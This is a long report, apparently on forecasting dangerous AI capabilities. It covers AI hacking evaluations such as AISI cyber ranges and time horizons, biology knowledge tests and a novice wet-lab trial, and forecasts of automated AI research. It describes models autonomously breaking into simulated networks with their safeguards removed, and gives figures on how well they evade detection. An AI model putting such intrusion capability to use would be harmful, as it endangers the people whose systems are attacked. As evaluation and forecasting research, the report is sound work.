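In November 2025 AISI estimated that hacking horizons doubled every 8 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the same rate for "some areas". In February 2026 AISI shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Then it tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both far exceeded the new trend. By May AISI couldn't tell whether these two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*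 points out that the GPT-5.5 result suggested the gains were not limited to one company's models.

In the waiting-time formula, the choice of doubling time shifts the forecast for an 8-hour horizon by 16 months. Eight hours is 30 times Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon, or 4.9 doublings. At 8 months per doubling, that takes 39 months from the model's release in September 2025, until around the start of 2029. At 4.7 months per doubling, it takes 23 months, until about the end of August 2027. About seven months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's long tasks on every attempt.

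AISI had tested how much its February estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or a wait of 20 to 25 months in this example. This was a reasonable check on the past data, but it couldn't show that the next models would deviate from the trend.

The example exaggerates the miss, partly because six tasks are too few to establish a model's time horizon. A model that could reliably solve only 61% of all the 8-hour hacking tasks AISI might have written would still have about a one in 20 chance of solving all six in a random selection. Taken literally, 4.9 doublings in seven months would mean one every six weeks, and there is far too little data to support that rate.

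The other reason is that the forecasts start from Sonnet 4.5, which AISI later described as below the frontier for hacking. A forecaster who started from the best model of the time would have predicted a shorter wait. But even with a starting horizon four times as long, the predicted waits are still 23 and 14 months.

METR's data on general software tasks would not have revealed the jump either. AISI calculated from these data that 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4 months. Hacking may have improved more suddenly than software work as a whole. METR's tasks may also have been too short to measure the full improvement, since METR considered its results above 16 hours unreliable.

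### Why a fixed token budget gives comparable but low scores

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organization, made a separate estimate using METR's method. It used 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the human times. In *Import AI 452*, Clark quotes Lyptus's finding that horizons at 50% success doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. Even at the faster rate, the 8-hour horizon in the example above would have been 28 months away.

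The strongest models that Lyptus tested, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, both above the trend. Those figures depend heavily on the token budget. With ten million tokens instead of two million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At 5.7 months per doubling, this 3.4-fold difference for the same model on the same tasks would move a forecast by ten months.

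Researchers fix the token budget so that a rise in the horizon reflects better models rather than more tokens. However, the cap can also stop a model that is still making progress, most often on long tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of AISI's six long tasks with the cap, and on all six without it. AISI keeps the cap partly because, without it, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

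AISI found that recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed token cap can also make growth look too slow. Suppose an old model has a 1-hour horizon with either a small or a large token budget. A year later, a new model has a horizon of 4 hours with the small budget and 12 hours with the large one. The horizon doubled every 6 months with the small budget and every 3.3 months with the large one.

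Attackers have no reason to stop at the 2.5 million tokens allowed on the shorter tasks, and extra tokens are cheap. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the same average price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2. A forecaster can use capped scores to compare models, but should use tests with a much larger token budget to estimate what an attacker could do.

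### From people with chatbots to agents

Two studies at RAND, a US research institute, show how quickly a result can go out of date when it depends on how people use a model. In the first, novices and more technical participants attempted capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver retrieves hidden text from a deliberately vulnerable system. They had eight hours and could consult chatbots based on the best models of August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant uplift from the chatbots, and the participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

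In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck.

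The comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting the model act for itself, because both changed at once. Running an agent with a model from August 2025 would have separated the two. One model also used progress that another had left on a target, so some of the times or costs may be too low. A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that the chatbots were useless, particularly when few people solved the hard challenges with or without help.

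Still, a chatbot could give good advice without producing much uplift, because a novice can make mistakes in following it. Suppose a challenge takes 30 steps, the chatbot always recommends the right one, and the novice carries out each step correctly 90% of the time. If one mistake ends the attempt, the novice succeeds only 4% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds on 74% of attempts, even though it chooses steps slightly less well than the chatbot.

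A proxy built on a person with a chatbot can therefore stay low while the model improves, because the person limits the result. This affects both uplift studies and exposure scores, which rate how much time a model saves a worker. RAND's first result was good evidence about novices using chatbots in 2025, but poor evidence about what the same novices could do eight months later, when they could hand the entire task to an agent.

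### What forecasters could see at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, the four proxies gave very different impressions of how close AI was to carrying out serious cyberattacks.

| Proxy | Evidence at the end of 2025 | What it suggested about hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-workable tasks | Hacking needs only a computer, but the best agent had passed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index | Possible without robots, but apparently distant |
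| Exposure scores | Security analysts scored near the top, as they had since 2023 | AI could speed up related work, with no date |
| Time horizons | AISI's hacking horizons doubled every 8 months | 8-hour tasks around the start of 2029 |
| Revenue | Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in a year, to $10 billion | AI was becoming more useful, with nothing specific to hacking |

Of the four proxies, only time horizons gave a date for hacking, and that date was more than two years too late. They were still the most useful proxy, because new test results let AISI correct the rate within three months. The 2023 exposure scores could not change. Security analysts' heavy use of AI showed that defenders found it helpful, but did not measure how well it could attack by itself.

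Ordinary test scores were a stronger warning than any of the four. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, tracks results on Cybench, a public hacking benchmark. The best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Irregular also tested models on private tasks they could not have seen in training. On the hardest of these, success rates stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late fall.

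Irregular nevertheless judged that models could not yet carry out fully autonomous intrusions, because they struggled to follow a plan over many steps and to recover from dead ends. It reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.2-Codex in *Model Evaluation*. Both assessments were fair at the time, and Irregular warned against assuming the limits would last. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

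A forecaster watching sales or usage would have learned little about Mythos Preview even after it existed, because Anthropic had restricted access to it. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, but the forecaster could not have told from the total whether Mythos Preview contributed.

Testing only when new models came out would also have missed progress. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development). It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that range before.

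Restrictions on a model can delay the spread of its abilities, but other developers may soon release models with similar abilities. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the 4-to-7-month gap held, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would reproduce a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

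### Horizons and capability thresholds

Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not have shown when models would reach the capability thresholds that developers use. AISI states that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, how the pace will change, or how well models would do against defended systems. Its fitted curve describes past data, and the forecasts calculated from it above are not AISI's own.

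In 2026, OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating for its models rose from High to Critical in about nine months. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Six months later, it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level. On November 17, it rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

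OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't specify a task length, so a forecaster would have had to guess which horizon corresponded to Critical. Treating a model as High before the evidence was conclusive avoided that problem, but it meant applying safeguards that might have been unnecessary.

### A test meant to last into 2027

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but Zero Energy had none and its security was much stronger. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

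AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that both models had solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time and cost of a typical success.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
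| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The pass rate went from zero to 100% with no readings in between. A pass-or-fail range therefore gives little advance warning, although AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Counting the steps a model completes, as AISI does on The Last Ones, can show progress earlier. Once models pass every run, researchers can still track time and cost, both of which fell by about 60% between the two Astra models.

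AISI disabled the models' safeguards against hacking for this test, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Zero Energy also had no security team watching for intruders, and its network was smaller than most companies'. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. According to Thesis9, they began in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The results are therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside.

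The lack of a security team may matter most. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had a 100% success rate in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for evading detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model therefore improved least at evading detection, which Zero Energy could hardly test. This is one company's measurement, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model that solves the range could do the same undetected in a guarded network.

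AISI thinks its results understate what the models can do. For the first time in its ranges, it saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools. Even so, the models may be capable of more than Zero Energy required and still fail against people actively trying to stop them. Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, though they warn that these cost far more to build and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

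### Why attacks lagged behind ability

Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several of them to search a test version of the institute's cloud platform for configuration mistakes, and fixed several real problems. By November 2026, software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

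Whether this will be enough is disputed. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, as Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). By then, five months after Mythos Preview, officials had seen record numbers of patches but no comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC's annual report in early November also described no matching rise in exploitation, though the agency's head expected incidents to increase sharply within months.

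Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both this and the earlier statement can be true, since criminals may have used AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The agency attributed much of the change to publicly available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It found that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

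These incidents are better evidence of how widely AI attack capabilities have spread than of what the best models can do. The NCSC reported a rise in attacks about seven and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An ability that doubles every 4.7 months would triple in that time. Even then, the attacks did not show the original research that AISI saw on Zero Energy. A forecaster who had waited for a rise in attacks before revising the 8-month doubling time would have kept using it throughout the period when it was most wrong.

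## Biological weapons: screen tests and laboratory work

A hacker can carry out an attack entirely through a computer, but someone making a biological weapon also has to work in a laboratory. That work takes both knowledge and manual skill, and researchers can test only the knowledge on a screen.

All four proxies are poor measures of this mixture of screen and laboratory work. Remote-workable tasks exclude laboratory work, O\*NET lists no job making weapons, METR's tasks mostly involve software, and revenue would barely reflect a use that developers try to block. Forecasters have therefore turned to more specific evidence, mainly knowledge tests and laboratory trials.

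### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity organization SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to test whether AI could help virologists when an experiment goes wrong. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322.

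Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in April 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, but SecureBio discovered this only about a year later.

Scores have kept rising. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). This score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it reflects what the model knows, not what an ordinary user could get from it. The test has also changed a little. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another developer's model, reports 279 questions in the full version, so old and new scores may not be exactly comparable.

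The virologists' low average partly reflects how SecureBio wrote the answers. Each correct answer represents a consensus among several virologists, and any one of them may miss it. Models may do well because they have learned from the whole field's writing. But o3 got more than half of the questions wrong, and a beginner may follow a bad suggestion that a virologist would often recognize and ignore.

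The test also leaves out general methods of molecular and cell biology, and some virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous. *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

Adoption would have been a worse guide to what AI can do than the test. SecureBio asked some of the virologists about both productivity and current use. Almost all expected a model this good to make them much more productive, but all said they did not currently use language models in their work.

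### What experts expected, and when it happened

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, under various assumptions about AI.

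| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on sales of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since 1.2% of 100,000 is 1,200.

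*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median respondent thought AI would not match a top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3 had already matched one by April 2025, so the forecast was at least five years too late. Some of this error probably came from underestimating what AI could already do, rather than how fast it would improve, because a public model had been ahead of the median virologist since early 2024.

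The test result raised the experts' estimate slightly more than the influenza scenario did (1.5% versus 1.25%). This is odd, because an AI that enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus would be much more direct evidence of danger than a high test score. The difference may be noise, but the experts seem to have treated the score as a sign of practical ability.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

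*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical ability directly. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

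Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to work out which materials they needed. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

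| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74–2.62) |

The main result, in the top row, depends on very few people, since only four participants with AI and five without it finished the core tasks. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the interval is consistent with a rate with AI from 1.6% to 17%.

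The trial was too small to rule out a large effect because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers expected. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate observed without AI, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results lean toward a modest benefit from AI. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. In the four tasks that the researchers divided into steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. The researchers also combined the three core tasks with pipetting and measuring RNA to estimate the effect on a typical task. They estimated a gain of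 about 40%, but the interval includes no effect, and they had not planned this analysis in advance.

The trial tested whether beginners could do separate laboratory tasks, not whether they could make a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to combine them and would not have this help, so the trial's results could overstate the attacker's chances.

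AI helped beginners much more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave people up to 13 hours to work on such computer tasks. Those with AI did significantly better on nearly all the tasks than those without it, and could match or beat experts. The group with AI used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the laboratory trial, so better models can't explain the difference.

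### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

The obvious explanation for the contrast is that a chatbot can't teach manual skill. This is consistent with both groups in the trial rating YouTube as their most helpful resource. The participants' records also contain evidence of a second cause.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the notebooks and chat logs. One task was to assemble DNA, and participants first had to choose the right pieces, which requires only a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of those completed the assembly. That would make the success rate for the manual part 21%.

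Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the earlier figure. This may overstate how well the others would have done, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, about half of the 60 had made a mistake before manual skill could decide the outcome.

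Models that beat most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) gave beginners wrong advice about a routine step done on a computer. The VCT missed this weakness because it doesn't cover general molecular biology. A broader knowledge test might have revealed the weakness without laboratory work.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. This is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models, but it doesn't show how many beginners would now succeed, because they would still need to be able to ask for the better advice and carry it out. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the newer models.

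### How forecasters misjudged the trial

Forecasters underestimated AI on the screen test but overestimated it in the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual share.

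| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists with strong forecasting records | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

This survey also casts doubt on the earlier estimate of 1.5%. It took place after o3 had matched the top team of virologists, so the condition for the higher risk had already been met. Yet the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different mixes of respondents, which could explain some of the gap. People may also say that a test result would change their estimates, then barely change them once the result is known.

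After learning the trial's result, respondents lowered their median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they would put the risk at 0.7%. The 2030 forecast looks low given how much the models' advice has reportedly improved, though respondents had just learned that earlier guesses were too high.

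### Too early on screen, too late at the bench

The figures for assembling DNA show how a forecast can be too high or too low. About 48% of those who requested materials got the computer part right, and 41% of those then succeeded at the manual part, for an overall success rate of 20%. The table changes one part at a time, using 95% as an assumed rate for excellent advice or skilled manual work.

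| Advice | Hands | Advice succeeds | Manual work succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 AI | Beginner | 48% | 41% | 20% |
| Excellent AI | Beginner | 95% | 41% | 39% |
| Mid-2025 AI | Skilled | 48% | 95% | 46% |
| Excellent AI | Skilled | 95% | 95% | 90% |

A forecaster who relies only on the knowledge test will date the danger too early, because AI scores approach the test's maximum while beginners still fail most of the time in the laboratory. If the threshold were outscoring the median virologist, AI would have crossed it in February 2024, 18 months before the end of a trial in which AI made no significant difference to the core tasks.

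A forecaster who assumes that AI can't contribute to physical work makes the opposite mistake. In the table, better advice nearly doubles a beginner's success rate without any robots. If AI's advice becomes good enough for a determined beginner in 2028, and robots that can do the laboratory work arrive in 2035, a forecaster who waits for the robots will recognize the risk seven years late.

In RAND's hacking studies, this kind of limit disappeared within eight months, once agents could do the whole task themselves. In biology, an agent can't take over this way unless a person or machine does the physical work for it.

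### Where the hands could come from

The simplest source of hands-on laboratory skill is a person with training. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people overestimate how much inexperience protects against misuse. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years, but they believe the simplest routes to misuse don't require that skill.

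The trial supports the first part of this argument. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult. The trial gives less support to the idea that such skills are enough, because only one in 15 participants in that group finished all three core tasks. More time might have helped, and an attacker would not be limited to eight weeks.

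*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, an automated laboratory system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and operate the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells. They therefore do not show that a beginner could use such a laboratory to do harm.

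Laboratory automation weakens the assumption that physical work stays out of AI's reach. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) expects that automated laboratories may allow AI to do research with no people involved within a decade. It also thinks remote-controlled and automated laboratories already reduce the need for years of practical training. The person requesting the work can then lack a skill that the laboratory's staff and machines have.

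However, the operator of an automated laboratory can refuse to run an experiment, a check that is missing when a beginner does the work by hand. AutoDNA simulates the instructions for its instruments before running them, which catches technical errors but not harmful intentions. Turner wants laboratories to review each experiment's purpose before it starts, control who has access and record who approved the work. A forecast that includes automated laboratories should therefore estimate both what their machines can do and how well they screen customers.

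### How developers judge their biology thresholds

Developers have to decide on safeguards without waiting for better trials. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one is about whether a model can help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. A model reaches the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

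Throughout 2026 Anthropic treated its strongest models as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. In June it described its decision on the higher threshold for Claude Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 later in the year, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic said it limited direct access to that model to vetted users and gave the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

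No public trial has shown that these models enable beginners to make a weapon, so treating the lower threshold as crossed is partly a precaution. The precaution is reasonable because the 2025 trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, and the newer models give better advice.

The two thresholds need different evidence. A beginner lacks manual skill, so a laboratory trial is the best test of the lower threshold. A well-funded group may already have a laboratory and trained staff, and lack only expert judgment. Tests on a screen could in principle measure help with that judgment, but the VCT's questions cover problems that experts have already solved. A question about a new weapon has no answer key, and researchers can't safely build the weapon to check the model's answer.

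Developers therefore rely heavily on expert opinion. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two pandemic specialists tried to get new threat ideas from GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. They found the model weak at combining known concepts creatively. But they were only two people using deliberately simple prompts, so a more persistent group might get further.

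OpenAI also had an outside company test how much of a several-week laboratory project the model could carry out in a simulation. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be cause for concern, so even a precise score would not let a forecaster predict when a model will reach that result.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy also puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. That model had saturated many of the company's concrete tests, which left more to judgment. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single score misses, but it is harder for outsiders to check and for forecasters to predict when it will change.

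In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. The doubt is justified, because a test of one model gives little information about the next, and a model could become more inventive without scoring much higher on troubleshooting questions. AISI could watch GPT-6 Astra successfully hack a simulated company, but biologists have no equally complete test that they could safely run to the end.

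## Automating AI research: forecasts built on task length

An AI company can automate its research on its own computers, without a biology laboratory or an outside customer. Its staff use models to write code, run experiments and help train the models' successors. If the successors are better at research, progress can keep accelerating, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that this could compress many years of progress into months.

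Developers treat faster AI research as a dangerous capability, even though it harms nobody directly, because it could produce hacking and weapons abilities before anyone has built safeguards against them.

### Why the first signs stay inside the company

Revenue and adoption figures are late indicators of automated AI research because developers use their models before customers do. A developer can speed up its research with a model it never sells, such as the Model 2 that Anthropic's staff were using in August.

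Most of the direct evidence is also private. Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of this risk relied on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size. It also criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

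Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Doubling researchers' productivity does not by itself double the rate of progress, which also depends on computing power and the choice of experiments.

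Randomized trials have become less useful for measuring the speedup. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its follow-up trial suggested that newer models do make developers faster, but some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer shows how much they get done.

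### From task length to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a forecasting model in December 2025 that starts from METR's time horizons. Its first milestone is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need. The model then estimates how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to reach that horizon, and simulates the growth of effective compute to project when that will happen. Slower growth in chips and staff delays the projected date, while help from AI brings it forward. Once coding is automated, the model simulates the automation of research taste (the skill of choosing and interpreting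 experiments), and then the feedback from automated research.

The required horizon is a guess. Kokotajlo cut his from three years of human work to one in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He also lowered his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. The dates below for his colleague Eli Lifland come from *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

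| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November milestone is harder. It is roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, so the forecasts moved forward by more than the table shows.

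### How much the required horizon matters

The effect of the required horizon depends on whether later doublings take more or less time than earlier ones. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and assumes that the first doubling takes 4.3 months. A year of work is about 2,000 hours.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% slower |
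|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 7.2 | December 2027 | August 2028 | August 2029 |
| One year | 10.7 | July 2028 | December 2029 | June 2032 |
| Three years | 12.3 | September 2028 | July 2030 | February 2034 |
| Ten years | 14.1 | November 2028 | February 2031 | March 2036 |

Raising the required time horizon from one year to three delays the forecast date by about two months if doublings get faster, seven months if they keep the same pace, and 20 months if they slow down. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date for a one-year horizon would be hard to reach if doublings kept the same pace.

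In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa notes the same sensitivity in the AI Futures Project's model. Changing one of its 33 parameters, which sets how the difficulty of each doubling in task length changes, can move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's own model has eight parameters, and its central estimate for 99% automation of AI R&D is about 2032.

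By August the forecasters gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They preferred it to task horizon because they did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This threshold is easier to reason about than a horizon in years, but the estimate of current uplift relies partly on employees' impressions of their own speed.

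### Research work that needs judgment

Task length also gives little information about work that no program can score. METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues therefore included two tasks that need judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. In the other, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found nothing useful in the designs.

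A score of zero shows that the designs fell short of what METR's researchers wanted, but not by how much. Still, the result fits earlier evidence from METR (2026), which reported in June that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker where they needed strategic judgment or had to anticipate an adversary.

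Anthropic measured judgment in another way in August, with a benchmark called TASTE. Experienced AI safety researchers compared 92 pairs of research proposals, and models had to predict which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, while another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the preferred proposals would have worked.

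If judgment lags, a forecast based on checkable tasks can be right about those tasks and wrong about research as a whole. Suppose a share j of researchers' time goes to judgment that AI can't speed up, and AI makes the rest s times faster. Research then speeds up by:

1 / (j + (1 − j)/s)

| Share of time spent on judgment | Other work 10 times faster | Other work instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
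| 25% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |

The formula assumes that researchers need as much judgment as before. They may need less if AI makes experiments so easy to run that researchers can try twenty ideas instead of picking the best one. But computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, so a researcher who learns more from each one is valuable.

### Can AI choose better experiments than experts?

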